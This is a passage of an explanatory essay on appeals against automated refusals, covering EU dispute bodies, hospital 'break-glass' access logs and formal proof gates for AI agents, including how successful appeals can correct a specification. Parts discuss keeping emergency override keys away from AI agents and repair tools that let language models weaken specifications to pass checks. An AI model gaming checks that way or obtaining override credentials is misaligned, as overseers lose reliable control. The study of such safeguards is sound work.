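The reversal rate was more informative in the cartoon case because every appeal concerned the same picture. Meta eventually reversed all the removals, so the error rate for that entry was 100%, and reviewers were wrong to reject the five appeals that failed. An operator should therefore calculate reversal rates for each rule as well as for the whole gate. A formal rule covers more varied cases than a hash does, so the operator should also record why each appeal succeeded. Ten reversals under the 90-day rule might come from ten misread dates or from one failure to allow for late parcels.

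Meta told the Board how many copies of the cartoon its software had removed but barred it from publishing the total, arguing that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. So outsiders can't tell whether the 215 appellants were most of the people affected or a tiny minority.

### Who appeals

Most people who lose a complaint to a platform go no further. Platforms left about 115 million appealed decisions in place in the act's first two years. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that the centre has received just over 65,000 disputes since November 2024. The periods differ and ten other bodies also hear disputes, but outside review clearly reaches very few of these people.

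People seem more likely to dispute a decision when they have more to lose. People trying to recover an account brought 44% of the centre's eligible disputes in the year to March 2026, while those trying to restore a post brought 16%, although platforms presumably remove far more posts than accounts. Few people would spend weeks disputing the removal of a comment that hardly anyone had seen, but an account may contain years of photographs or provide someone's income.

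Belgium, Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia produced the most eligible disputes per head, probably partly because two of the groups that submit disputes in bulk are based in Belgium and Slovakia. The ranking could therefore mislead a regulator looking for the countries with the worst moderation. The centre's report doesn't break down appellants by income, age or education, so it cannot show whether poorer people appeal less often, as Amsterdam's officials feared.

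Many users may not know that out-of-court dispute settlement bodies exist. Appeals Centre Europe reports that platforms have made no progress in telling users clearly about them. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, also lists this among the system's five main problem areas, along with the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions.

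The European Commission has put more pressure on platforms over their internal complaint systems. It issued preliminary findings against Meta in October 2025, after which the law firm RPC warned in *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) of fines of up to 6% of global revenue. On 30 November 2026, the Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that Meta must make its complaint systems on Facebook and Instagram easily accessible within four months.

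Fees also affect who complains. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested an external dispute procedure in a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. According to Sullivan and colleagues, the procedure made platforms' decisions more accurate when its rulings bound the platform and complainants paid a substantial fee, refunded only if they won. The final law kept neither condition. It allows a small refundable fee, but competition between the dispute bodies has driven that fee to zero.

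Sullivan and colleagues, who work with platforms through an industry partnership, argue that free disputes encourage quantity at the expense of quality. They may be right that some fee would discourage hopeless complaints, but it would also discourage people who were in the right but could not tell whether they would win, such as a borrower given only a vague explanation. And if mainly weak cases dropped out, the reversal rate would rise without the rules improving.

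### Who should do the work of finding mistakes

Appeals make the people harmed by a mistake do much of the work of finding it. If each of the 165 million complaints to platforms took only five minutes, users spent nearly 14 million hours on them. In the cartoon case, at least 215 people had to challenge the same error. An operator that saves money by checking less carefully can shift that work to its users.

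Some of that work is hard to transfer, because the person refused may be the only one who knows what went wrong. A reviewer checking the shop's records would see a 95-day-old order and a 90-day limit. Only the customer could say that the agent had misread her message. For factual errors like this, an operator needs appeals and should make them as easy as possible. It has less excuse for waiting for complaints when the rule itself is faulty, because it already has the rule, the written policy and the record of everyone refused.

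Organisations can take on some of the work of appealing. The Digital Services Act lets users authorise a non-profit to exercise their rights for them, and a human-rights group's collective complaint led to Uber's fine. Three civil society organisations submitted more than 1,000 eligible disputes to Appeals Centre Europe about posts that platforms had left up, and the centre sided with them in 68% of those disputes. Groups like these can find things that were wrongly allowed, which a refused customer has no reason to report.

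The organisations have had less success getting anything changed. Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of cases in which the platforms carried out its decisions on those 1,000 disputes. It also rules on each dispute separately, without general observations about policy, so the organisations have to piece together the pattern themselves. The centre did share examples from their disputes when the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services asked it about wider risks. A shop that accepted group complaints should let the groups name a rule, so that one complaint about late parcels could put the 90-day rule itself under review.

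Auditing refusals that nobody contested can reveal wrongful ones without any complaints. Suppose an operator has a competent person examine 400 of its 10,000 refusals, picked at random. Gate A's sample would contain about 8 wrongful refusals and Gate B's about 80. Chance would shift these numbers a little, but the two gates would still be easy to tell apart, even though their appeals looked the same.

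A random sample can still miss a rare fault. If one badly drafted rule caused only 10 of the 10,000 refusals, a sample of 400 would have about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. The operator can reduce this problem by sampling some refusals under every rule, which a gate's denial records make easy.

Meta already did some auditing when the Oversight Board examined the cartoon. It monitored the accuracy of individual banks, often through user feedback, and checked the reviewers who chose what to add to them. But audits that rely on user feedback, like appeals, miss people who stay silent. The Board found that Meta had no accuracy figures for particular policies, and so no concrete benchmark for improvement.

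Outside auditors of a gate would need the original request and the evidence behind the recorded facts, as well as a count of decisions. The European Commission runs a public database of the reasons platforms give for their moderation decisions, but researchers can't use it to judge whether a removal was right because the entries don't include the removed posts. If the evidence is a conversation or a document that only the customer has, the auditor should contact some of the people in the sample, including those who never complained.

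## Emergency override of access rules in hospitals

An audit comes too late for someone who needs an answer within minutes. Hospitals faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Their record systems restrict which staff may open which patients' records, and a wrongful refusal could leave a doctor treating an unconscious patient without knowing about an allergy. Many hospitals therefore let staff override a refusal themselves and account for it afterwards, which is known as "break-glass" access. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* (Stark, Gewald and colleagues, 2018) traces the name to breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm. These systems are not proof-gated, but their logs record how staff use an override that is always a few clicks away.

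### From the refusal to the review

Hospitals typically use role-based access, which gives staff the permissions that go with their jobs. Suppose a surgical ward asks a heart specialist to see a patient who has collapsed. The specialist doesn't work on that ward, so the system refuses to open the record. Four steps usually follow:

1. The specialist chooses the override and gives a reason, from a list or in free text.
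2. The system opens the record at once, without waiting for anyone's approval.
3. The system logs who opened the record, when and why.
4. Someone later checks whether the reason was a proper one.

*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* proposes a record that patients carry on a card. It allows overrides only in true emergencies, and requires a stated reason, an automatic log and a later review for each one. The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* tells hospitals that allow such access to follow up every use as a nonconformity, or departure from normal procedure. Staff may even open information that the patient has asked to keep closed, but only if the danger to the patient's life and health is serious enough.

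In Norway, hospitals must treat clear misuse as a data breach, according to Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*. In Germany, according to Stark and colleagues, staff may look at a record only to treat the patient or for a few other purposes, such as billing, and breaking this law is a crime that can lead to prison.

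An emergency override affects the patient, whose privacy it sets aside. Helsenorge's *Patient records* explains that Norway's public health portal gives patients a list of the hospital employees who have opened their records. A patient who sees an unfamiliar name can complain about that specific access, much as a refused customer can use a denial record to appeal.

### How often staff use the exception

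Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system. They found that staff used exceptions to the access rules too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Nobody could audit the logs for misuse because they were too large and many of the reasons staff gave were too uninformative.

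*Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, a later study by Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, describes the access rules that Hospital Italiano, a 750-bed teaching hospital in Buenos Aires, Argentina, introduced in July 2013. Before then, any member of staff with a valid login could open any record. Under the new rules, for example, a doctor who had seen an outpatient in the last 180 days, or had an appointment booked with them, could open the record directly. Staff whom the rules did not cover had to choose a reason from a pop-up window, but nobody checked the reason before the record opened.

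Over the next year, staff opened records 20.5 million times and had to give a reason about 3.1 million times (15%). About a million of the reasons were free text, and 52% of these were nonsense or abbreviations of uncertain meaning. Staff then used the free-text option much less. The researchers suspect that staff had learned that another option, "patient under my care", took only two clicks.

Neither hospital's log looks like a record of emergencies, and both are too large to review by hand. The Buenos Aires hospital logged about 8,400 stated reasons a day, so spending one minute on each would take 140 hours of work a day. A Norwegian thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, simulated the problem and concluded that a large hospital could not audit all its exceptions, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. According to *Explanation-Based Auditing*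 (2011), hospitals commonly checked their logs only after a complaint or when the patient was famous.

Software can narrow the search for misuse. *Explanation-Based Auditing* proposes setting aside every access that the hospital's data can explain, perhaps because it matches an appointment. Stark and colleagues sorted more than 60,000 accesses at a German university hospital into plausible and questionable ones, so that its data-protection officer could focus on the questionable ones instead of checking random samples. The hospital should still sample a few of the plausible ones, or it won't learn which kinds of misuse the software misses.

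### What routine use reveals about the rule

When people override a rule every day, they may be abusing the exception, or the rule may have left out part of their normal work. Their stated reasons can help show which. In Buenos Aires, nutrition staff wrote 19% of the free-text reasons, the largest identifiable group. Referrals and billing each accounted for about 12%.

A dietitian planning a patient's meals is not responding to an emergency. The hospital presumably wanted dietitians to see what they needed, but nobody had written a rule for them, and that omission was an error in the specification. Billing is less clear, because the hospital first has to decide whether the underlying rule should let billing clerks see clinical notes at all.

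An overused exception also hides real misuse. An employee who looks up a neighbour's diagnosis and clicks "patient under my care" leaves the same log entry as thousands of colleagues doing their jobs, so it makes sense to remove prompts that serve little purpose. In *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, the American Medical Association advises health systems against requiring break-glass access for the records of all their own employees, and suggests requiring it only for the records of employees who ask for it.

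A low number of overrides is harder to interpret. The rule may fit the work well, or it may be so loose that staff rarely need an exception. Staff may also have given up on overrides and asked colleagues with wider access to look up records for them.

### Revising the rules from the logs

Gunter, Liebovitz and Malin (2011), in *Experience-based access management*, turn this use of logs into a method. They distinguish an ideal model, the access that professional and legal standards would allow, from the enforced model, the access that the software actually allows. They add an expected model, built from access logs and other operational information, to represent where the other two differ. A technique called "access rules informed by probabilities" then helps the organisation write better rules.

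Suppose the logs show that dietitians open the records of patients on their own wards almost every day, but almost never open other patients' records. The expected model would treat access within their own wards as normal. If the hospital judged this access proper, it could add a rule permitting it, and the dietitians would no longer need the override. A dietitian who opened the record of a patient on another ward would then stand out.

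The hospital's agreement is essential because the logs record everything people do, including things they shouldn't. If enough people opened famous patients' records out of curiosity, a model built only from the logs would classify that as normal. Someone has to compare each proposed rule with the ideal model before adopting it.

Alassia and colleagues did something similar by hand, using the free-text reasons to find types of access that their rules had missed. They planned to add those types to the rules and to restrict access in general, while keeping an emergency button that would trigger an audit by email. This combination is sensible because an emergency button is easier to supervise once ordinary work no longer depends on it.

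The operator of a proof gate could use its denial records and overrides in the same way. The probabilities would only suggest a rule, which the operator would then write as an exact condition, so they would not weaken the proofs. But if the gate allowed no overrides, its records would only list the blocked actions, with no evidence of how they would have turned out.

### The case against any override

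As with the disputed airline refund, after a single override the operator can no longer guarantee that every action satisfied the specification. Opponents of overrides conclude that if the gate wrongly blocks an action, the operator should revise the specification, verify the new version and submit the action again.

The hospital logs give this argument some support, because they show how quickly an exception can become routine. An override also makes it less urgent to correct a rule, if dietitians can click through the refusals it causes. And an attacker who cannot defeat the proofs may be able to deceive a tired employee who holds an override key.

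But revising a rule takes time, and a patient who needs a drug within ten minutes cannot wait for someone to write and verify a new one. Better drafting will not remove the problem either. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, observes that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis access to information takes precedence over privacy. Ferreira (2010), in *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*, likewise treats break-glass access as a controlled way to handle unforeseen situations.

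When staff can't override a block, they may do the job outside the system, where there is no log. However, hospital practice supports only some kinds of override. Clinicians have professional training and careers to lose, so hospitals can let them act first and explain later. A shop that let customers override its refund rule in the same way would have to refund everyone who asked. The threat of dismissal or prison doesn't deter an AI agent, so a named person must authorise the override rather than the agent itself.

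### Writing the override into the specification

The two positions are less far apart if the specification itself says when an override is valid. Let S(a) mean that action a satisfies the ordinary rules, B(a) that a valid emergency request covers it, and H(a) that it belongs to a set of actions that no emergency can justify. The gate then enforces two conditions:

Run(a) → ¬H(a) ∧ (S(a) ∨ B(a))

B(a) → SignedByAuthorisedPerson(a) ∧ ReasonGiven(a) ∧ Logged(a)

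The operator can no longer prove that every action satisfied the ordinary rules, but it can still prove that no action in H ran and that every departure from the ordinary rules has a signature, a stated reason and a log entry. If the AI agent has no access to the signing keys, the operator can also prove that everything the agent did without a human signature satisfied S.

No proof can show that the emergency was real or that the stated reason was true. The gate can confirm only that someone supplied what the rule requires. The same limit applies to a formal rule that requires human review before a driver loses an account.

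*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) tests a small version of this design on an artificial policy. Across 8,000 requests, the break-glass branch never applied to a request in the hard-forbidden set, and the system flagged all 244 of the branch's interventions for audit. The tests covered every stated case, which is enough for a small artificial policy, but a hospital with far more possible requests would need a general proof.

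*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes another design, a gate for AI agents that manage computer infrastructure. In an emergency, a certified human operator can sign a request under a separate policy. The gate checks the signature, runs the action only if the emergency policy allows it, raises an alert and permanently records the override. The overrides fall outside the paper's theorem about the agent's own actions, and the paper argues that they do not weaken it because the agent cannot obtain the emergency credentials.

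That is convincing for a theorem about who authorised each action, but an override can break a guarantee about the state of the whole system. Suppose a hospital's gate limits a patient to 4 grams of a painkiller a day. The patient has had 3 grams when a doctor overrides the gate to give 2 more. If the gate counts only the doses it approved itself, it will calculate that 1 gram remains and allow another dose, although the patient has already had 5. Each later proof depends on its starting facts being true, so the gate must read the real state again after every override.

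An operator can also limit how much an override unlocks. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a system that requires verified evidence of the emergency and releases only the smallest set of records relevant to it. A doctor treating a suspected heart attack might see the patient's heart tests and medicines but not their psychiatric notes. This protects privacy, but the software may misjudge what is relevant and still block records the doctor needs. Requiring more evidence will also mean that more people are wrongly refused an override.

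Emergency rules will change over time. According to *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026), existing tools can verify a policy only once it is fully specified. The paper proposes instead checking which of a policy's commitments would survive later extensions. If an operator could prove that the actions in H would stay forbidden whatever emergency rules it added, it could write a new rule quickly without risking the most important limits.

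A person whose request wrongly falls into H has no emergency route, so H should be short, and someone other than the operator should be able to challenge it in advance. With that safeguard, an override written into the gate's specification is better than none, provided the operator treats repeated overrides as evidence that the specification needs repair.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

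Break-glass access is an extreme form of interim relief, which is temporary protection until a reviewer decides a case. Clinicians immediately grant themselves full access. That may be necessary in an emergency, but most appeals leave time to arrange something more limited.

Hospitals face a hard choice about emergency access because the harm from wrongly opening a record or wrongly keeping it closed is usually permanent. A doctor cannot unread a record, and Stark and colleagues point out that leaked health information can do irreversible damage. But a patient who dies because the record stayed closed has suffered a greater loss, so hospitals accept the risk to privacy and rely on the log and the threat of punishment to limit it.

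A simple calculation makes the comparison explicit. Let p be the probability that the refusal was wrongful, W the lasting harm from waiting if it was, and A the lasting harm from acting if the refusal was right. Interim relief is worthwhile when

pW > (1 − p)A, which is the same as p > A ÷ (A + W).

Suppose a week's review would cost a suspended driver €600 in earnings, while a dishonest driver could take €200 in false fares in that week. The company should restore the account if there is more than a 25% chance that the suspension was wrong. If it promised to repay lost earnings after a successful appeal, the driver's loss from waiting would fall sharply, and waiting would be fairer to a driver who could afford it. A driver who needed the money for that week's rent would still suffer lasting harm.

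The case for waiting also weakens if the later decision would be no better informed, as the forum post *adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* points out. If the reviewer already has the customer's delivery note, the shop should decide the appeal and not spend time on temporary measures.

Courts apply broadly similar tests when someone asks for a temporary order. For a gate, an operator could grant interim relief when the following conditions hold:

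- Serious harm is likely before a reviewer can decide, and later payment would not repair it.
- The person has some evidence that the refusal was wrong, such as a doctor's letter.
- The measure does no more than the situation requires, and the operator chooses a reversible one if it would work.
- The measure stays outside H and does not move a serious risk onto someone else.
- The measure ends on a fixed date, and a named person must decide the appeal by then.

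In a life-threatening emergency, a clinician's judgment may have to serve as the evidence. The table applies these conditions to the earlier examples.

| Refusal | Harm from waiting | Harm from acting wrongly | Possible interim measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop refund of $450 | Small for most people | The shop may not recover the money | A quick decision |
| Airline cancellation | The flight leaves with the dispute unresolved | The airline refunds a fare it could have kept | Release the seat now and decide on the refund later |
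| Driver's account | Lost income | More fraud, or danger to passengers | Restore the account unless the allegation concerns safety |
| Drug ordered by a doctor | Possibly permanent | Possibly permanent | Another suitable drug that the gate allows |
| Electricity dispatch plan | Households lose power | Damage to the grid or a wider blackout | A smaller plan within the safety limits |

The airline case shows that an operator can sometimes split an action in two. The bereaved passenger isn't going to fly, so the airline can release her seat without taking away anything she wants, and it can keep the money until someone has read her appeal.

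The drug order is the hardest case. Suppose the gate blocks an antibiotic because the patient's record lists an allergy, and the doctor believes the entry is a mistake. If another antibiotic would work, the doctor should use it while someone checks the record. If none would, the doctor has to compare the risk from the infection with the risk from an allergic reaction. The gate's proof doesn't help with this comparison, because it establishes only that the order breaks the allergy rule.

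A household that loses power cannot ask for interim relief in time, because it doesn't know that a gate refused anything. The operator has to arrange protection for such households beforehand, for example by setting up an alert to an engineer whenever a refusal would cut off homes.

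## Turning a successful appeal into a corrected specification

When the bereaved passenger wins her appeal, an override would get her the refund but leave the gate to refuse the next passenger who has lost a relative. To prevent that, the airline must change the specification without letting through cancellations that nobody meant to allow. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, argue that developers should use observed failures to improve the specifications of AI agents. For a successful appeal, this could take eight steps:

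1. Record the appeal as a counterexample, with the facts, the gate's verdict and the verdict the reviewer considers right.
2. Find the clause responsible.
3. Draft the smallest change that admits this case and others like it.
4. Rerun past requests, both allowed and refused, and examine every verdict that changes.
5. Prove the safety properties again.
6. Get approval from whoever owns the underlying rule.
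7. Publish the new version.
8. Reopen similar refusals.

The passenger should get her refund as soon as she wins, because the later steps may take weeks. Researchers have built tools for several of these steps, but no known study has tested the whole procedure on real appeals.

### From an appeal to a test case

An appeal that succeeded on a corrected fact gives no reason to change the rule, and neither does a goodwill payment. *PolicyBank* makes a similar distinction between an agent that fails to follow the written policy and one that follows it when the policy itself does not match what the organisation wants. Only the second kind of failure gives the airline a counterexample to its specification. The passenger's would look like this:

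(economy, booked four days ago, flight operating, insured, death in the family) → allow

The current rule returns "deny" for the same facts.

*PolicyBank* also shows how much a reviewer's reasons can help. It describes an agent that keeps notes on how to interpret its policy. A second model revises the notes after each task, using a developer's feedback. The researchers tested the agent on new variations of airline cases that the written policy handled badly. Without any notes, it succeeded 1% of the time. Pass-or-fail feedback raised this to 31%, and adding a sentence about what the agent should have done raised it to 74%. With a clarification written by a person, it reached 90%. An appeals log that contains only "upheld" or "reversed" would therefore leave out much of what the reviewer knows.

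Some complaints are never logged. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a gate blocks a cancellation and the customer demands that a supervisor override it. The agent repeats the policy and ends the conversation, which the benchmark counts as correct. An airline that wanted to learn from its refusals would have to record the customer's demand as an appeal.

The responsible clause is hard to identify. The airline allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds. *Think Before You Act* (2026) notes that a list of independent checks cannot express this rule. All four conditions were false for this passenger, so relaxing any of them could allow her to cancel. For example, an engineer could change "24 hours" to "five days", but that one edit would let every economy passenger cancel for any reason during those five days.

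The reviewer's explanation points to the insurance condition instead. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automates this kind of tracing for programming problems. It splits a written description into single requirements and links every test to the requirements it checks. In one example, a failed test is traced to the requirement about breaking ties, so the model rewrites only that clause. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system scored 86.6% on a benchmark for writing specifications, and across models it improved on the baselines by up to 31.8 percentage points. However, a reference program supplied the right answers for its tests, whereas an airline has only the reviewer's ruling, which may be mistaken.

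### Three ways to admit the passenger

Let Old(r) mean that the current rule allows the cancellation of reservation r, and let r₀ be the passenger's own reservation. The airline could add any one of these lines:

- One passenger: Allowed(r) ← r = r₀
- Bereavement: CoveredReason(r) ← Bereavement(r)
- Hardship: CoveredReason(r) ← Hardship(r)

The cases that each line newly permits are those the new rule allows and the old one did not:

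N₁(r) = ¬Old(r) ∧ r = r₀

N₂(r) = ¬Old(r) ∧ Insured(r) ∧ Bereavement(r)

N₃(r) = ¬Old(r) ∧ Insured(r) ∧ Hardship(r)

If every bereavement counts as hardship, each set contains the one before it. Six passengers, none of whom meets any of the three conditions unrelated to insurance, illustrate how the sets differ.

| Passenger | Current rule | One passenger | Bereavement | Hardship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
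| The appellant | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Insured, another death in the family | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Insured, lost her job | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Insured, changed her mind | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Uninsured, death in the family | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Insured, ill | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The exception for one passenger is the smallest change, but it is an override written into the rules, so the airline should look for the smallest change that doesn't mention a particular person or reservation.

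The bereavement clause meets that test and, on the evidence of a single appeal, is the best of the three, but it still needs a definition of "family". Hall and Eiers (2026) describe a way to find such gaps in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. They had a language model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times, then compared the translations using a solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a formula. For twelve requirements, the translations differed in meaning. For instance, one requirement covered flow rates from 0 to 200 millilitres a minute and another from 200 to 400, and the translations differed in how they treated exactly 200. The same test might show that "family" leaves open whether an unmarried partner counts, but the airline would still have to decide.

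The hardship clause would help the passenger who lost her job, but somebody has to decide what counts as hardship. Barke and Murali use "rotten" food as an example of a term that a fallible model may have to judge. If a model also judged hardship, the gate could prove that it had applied the rule to the model's judgement, but not that the judgement was right. A drafting slip could also make the clause much broader. If an engineer wrote Allowed(r) ← Hardship(r), passengers without insurance would qualify too.

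In some narrow cases, software can calculate the smallest change a specification needs. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lift that must arrive within 30 seconds but has to switch to a slower backup motor when its main one fails. The paper's algorithm looks for a run in which the lift arrives too late, extends the time limit just enough to cover that run, and checks again. It repeats this until every run meets the limit, perhaps at 60 seconds, or until it establishes that no limit would work. The paper proves that any limit the algorithm finds is the tightest that holds.

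The algorithm changes only time limits, which may not be enough to correct the shop's refund rule. If the shop wrongly refused a refund on a 95-day-old order, the smallest extension would raise the limit from 90 days to 95. A customer whose parcel took a week longer to arrive would then have to appeal too. The right correction is to count the days from delivery, which changes the structure of the rule.

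### Exceptions over defaults in Catala

Laws often state a general rule and then add exceptions, sometimes several paragraphs later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed around this pattern. One of the paper's examples is the American tax rule on selling a home. The seller can generally exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from taxable income, but some married couples can exclude up to $500,000. A Catala program defines the cap as $250,000 and then adds the higher figure as an exception, with the conditions a couple must meet.

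Catala's basic expression has this form:

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩

The program first evaluates the exceptions e₁ to eₙ. If exactly one applies, its value is the answer. If none applies and the condition c is true, the answer is the default value v. If none applies and c is false, the expression has no value. If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops with a conflict error.

That last case could arise at the airline. Suppose that insurance does not cover a reason for cancelling by default, that health or weather is an exception, and that an engineer adds bereavement as a second exception. A passenger who falls ill after a death in the family now meets both. Under the 2021 definition, the program stops with an error even though both exceptions give the same answer, and a gate that treats errors as refusals would block her. The old rule would have let her cancel because she was ill. The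 engineer can avoid this by combining the two conditions into one exception or by ranking one exception above the other.

In a Catala file, each paragraph of the law comes directly before the code that implements it. An appellant's adviser who thought the code had omitted an exception could find the paragraph that states it and check the code below. Merigoux and colleagues recommend that a programmer and a lawyer write the code together, and they chose a wordy syntax that lawyers found easier to read. They also proved the core steps of the compiler correct, but that proof does not show that the lawyer and programmer understood the law.

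The method has found at least one real error. Merigoux and colleagues say they uncovered a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the Catala version agreed with the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another program for calculating benefits.

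Catala is meant for laws that amount to calculations and leave little to human judgement. It would suit the bereavement clause if the airline defined which relatives count and what evidence it accepts. It could also record where a hardship exception applies, but a person would have to decide whether there was hardship.

### Rerunning old cases and proving properties again

The airline can run the old and new rules on its past cancellation requests to check that the change hasn't broken anything that used to work, as programmers do with regression tests. Each of the three proposed lines only adds a way to qualify, so none can turn an earlier approval into a refusal. An edit that rewrites a clause could do that, as the conflict between two Catala exceptions shows.

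The airline should review past refusals that become approvals under the corrected specification. For the bereavement clause, these should all involve insured passengers who had lost a relative. An approval for a passenger who merely changed her plans would suggest that the clause is too broad. But if the airline's tests treated every past refusal as correct, they would reject the correction that the appeal called for.

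A log also contains only the cases that arose. *CUTECat* (2024) automatically generates further tests for legal rules written in Catala, and produced hundreds of thousands of different tests for French and American laws in under seven hours of computing time. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a system that corrects tax-form code in repeated rounds and runs all its test cases in each round, so a correction that broke another case would show up in the next round.

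A solver can compare two rules without relying on a list of cases. It searches for any situation that the new rule allows and the old one forbids, then for the reverse. Hall and Eiers deliberately introduced 64 faults into the dialysis requirements, one at a time, and this comparison detected 63 of them. All 64 altered sets of requirements were still consistent, so a consistency check alone would have missed every fault, including one that reversed the machine's response to dangerously cold fluid.

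The next step is to prove the safety properties again, and the design of the gate affects how much work this takes. Sankar and colleagues' theorem covers every policy written in LeanGuard's language, so it still applies after the airline edits its cancellation rule. A new bereavement clause would also leave the separate identity and ownership requirements in force.

Proofs about the particular policy may fail, and some should. Suppose the airline had proved that every cancellation allowed only because of insurance had a health or weather reason. The bereavement clause makes that statement false, so the airline must replace the statement. But if a proof that customers can cancel only their own reservations also failed, that would mean the engineer had made a mistake.

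Safety proofs can't show that the gate now lets the right people through. Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, gives a striking example involving a software lock that only one process may hold at a time. A language model wrote a specification of the lock that passed all three safety checks, but the specification failed to release the lock in any of the 11 recorded releases. The airline should therefore also prove a duty, such as this one:

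Insured(r) ∧ Bereavement(r) → Allowed(r)

If a later edit removed the right to cancel after a bereavement, this proof would fail and alert the engineer before another passenger had to appeal.

### What repair experiments have found

Dubray also tested whether language models could repair their own specifications when shown their errors. The models received recorded steps from the real lock, with the result their specification predicted and the result that occurred. After one round, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 25 correct steps out of 28 to all 28, and Claude Fable 5 went from 14 to 28. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired its specification fully in some runs and only partly in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at six correct steps after three rounds.

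All the repaired specifications also passed ten kinds of step that the models had not seen. This is limited evidence that the repairs were correct, because nothing should have changed in any of the ten, so a specification that blocked every change would also have passed. On Raft, a much more complicated system for keeping several computers in agreement, none of 20 first attempts passed every check, and one of the four models did worse after a round of repair.

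The best evidence for using concrete examples comes from a separate experiment by Hall and Eiers. A language model answered 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation, and a solver checked the answers against the formal requirements. The model could revise a rejected answer up to five times. Its final accuracy was 55.4% with no feedback and 80.0% when the solver identified the violated requirements. Accuracy rose to 98.5% when the solver also supplied a counterexample, a state of the machine that satisfied the requirements but contradicted the answer.

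This suggests that an engineer or model may find a fault more easily from a complete case than from the name of a failed rule. But the experiment kept the requirements fixed and used them to determine which answers were right, whereas the passenger disputes the specification itself. The solver would find no counterexample in her appeal, because the refusal agrees with the specification. Only a person who compared the rule with its purpose could supply one.

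Other researchers have tried to stop repair tools from making good specifications worse. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses fixed checks to look for faults such as missing objects or contradictory requirements. It keeps a rewrite only if the rewrite reduces the faults those checks detect, and it rejects some rewrites that get a better result by relaxing the specification. The system broke 1.3% of specifications that had been correct, compared with 11.8% when a language model criticised and rewrote its own work.

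An airline would want that kind of caution, but it would not have helped the passenger. The health-or-weather clause runs properly and contradicts nothing, so the checks would probably not flag it for change. She is also asking for a weaker restriction, which these safeguards discourage. The tool would need an approved ruling that specified which restriction to relax and how far.

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) limits each repair to the faulty block of a specification, so that a model can't weaken the rest to pass its tests. Experts still found errors in 21 of 300 problems that had passed the automatic checks. Each specification came in two forms, one for proofs and one for running tests. In nine cases both forms contained the same misreading of the problem, so proving that they agreed could not reveal the error. An airline should therefore have someone compare the new clause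 with the written policy, even when every test and proof succeeds.

### When appeals push a rule the wrong way

People who appeal aren't a random sample of those refused, so a clause based on their cases may not fit anyone else. If ten bereaved passengers have appealed, the airline could draft the clause from five of the cases and test it on the other five. It should also test the clause on some refusals that nobody contested. With only one appeal, the reviewer can write variations of it, as *PolicyBank* does, by changing the passenger, simplifying the story or adding an unrelated request. For this clause, one variation might involve a grandparent's death and another a close friend's.

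Appeal rulings may also conflict. Suppose one reviewer allows an insured passenger to cancel because of a family matter and another refuses a passenger with the same reason. If the gate receives identical facts in both cases, no rule can reproduce both rulings. Either one ruling is wrong or the reviewers relied on a fact that the gate doesn't record. The airline must find out which before anyone edits the rule.

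*PolicyBank* shows how this can happen with the same insurance clause. After one correction, the system broadened the clause so far that it allowed a voluntary cancellation the agent should have refused, according to the benchmark. The system then narrowed the clause to unforeseen reasons. The paper presents this as reaching the true requirement, but its written clarification lets an insured passenger cancel for any stated reason, and one of its test cases accepts a "change of plans". The policy's owner would have to settle that disagreement, because more examples of both kinds would only prolong it.

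Some people may appeal on false grounds to get a rule loosened. For example, a reseller with 40 unsold, insured tickets worth €300 each might persuade the airline to adopt a broad hardship clause by telling one convincing story. The reseller could then tell the agent a similar story for every ticket and recover €12,000. *PolicyBank* assumes that feedback comes from a trusted developer and leaves hostile feedback to future research.

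The airline can defend itself by checking a death certificate with the authority that issued it and by counting independent passengers rather than appeals. It can also write the evidence requirement into the clause, so that Bereavement(r) is true only when a member of staff has verified a document. Most importantly, appeals should trigger a review and never change the rule automatically. Each check will delay some honest passengers, so the airline could accept a funeral notice if a certificate takes weeks to arrive.

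A refusal may also have protected someone. If the passenger's brother is on the same reservation and still wants to fly, cancelling it would take away his seat. He has no reason to appeal against a refusal that helped him, and may not even know about it. Appeals against refusals therefore push a rule only towards allowing more.

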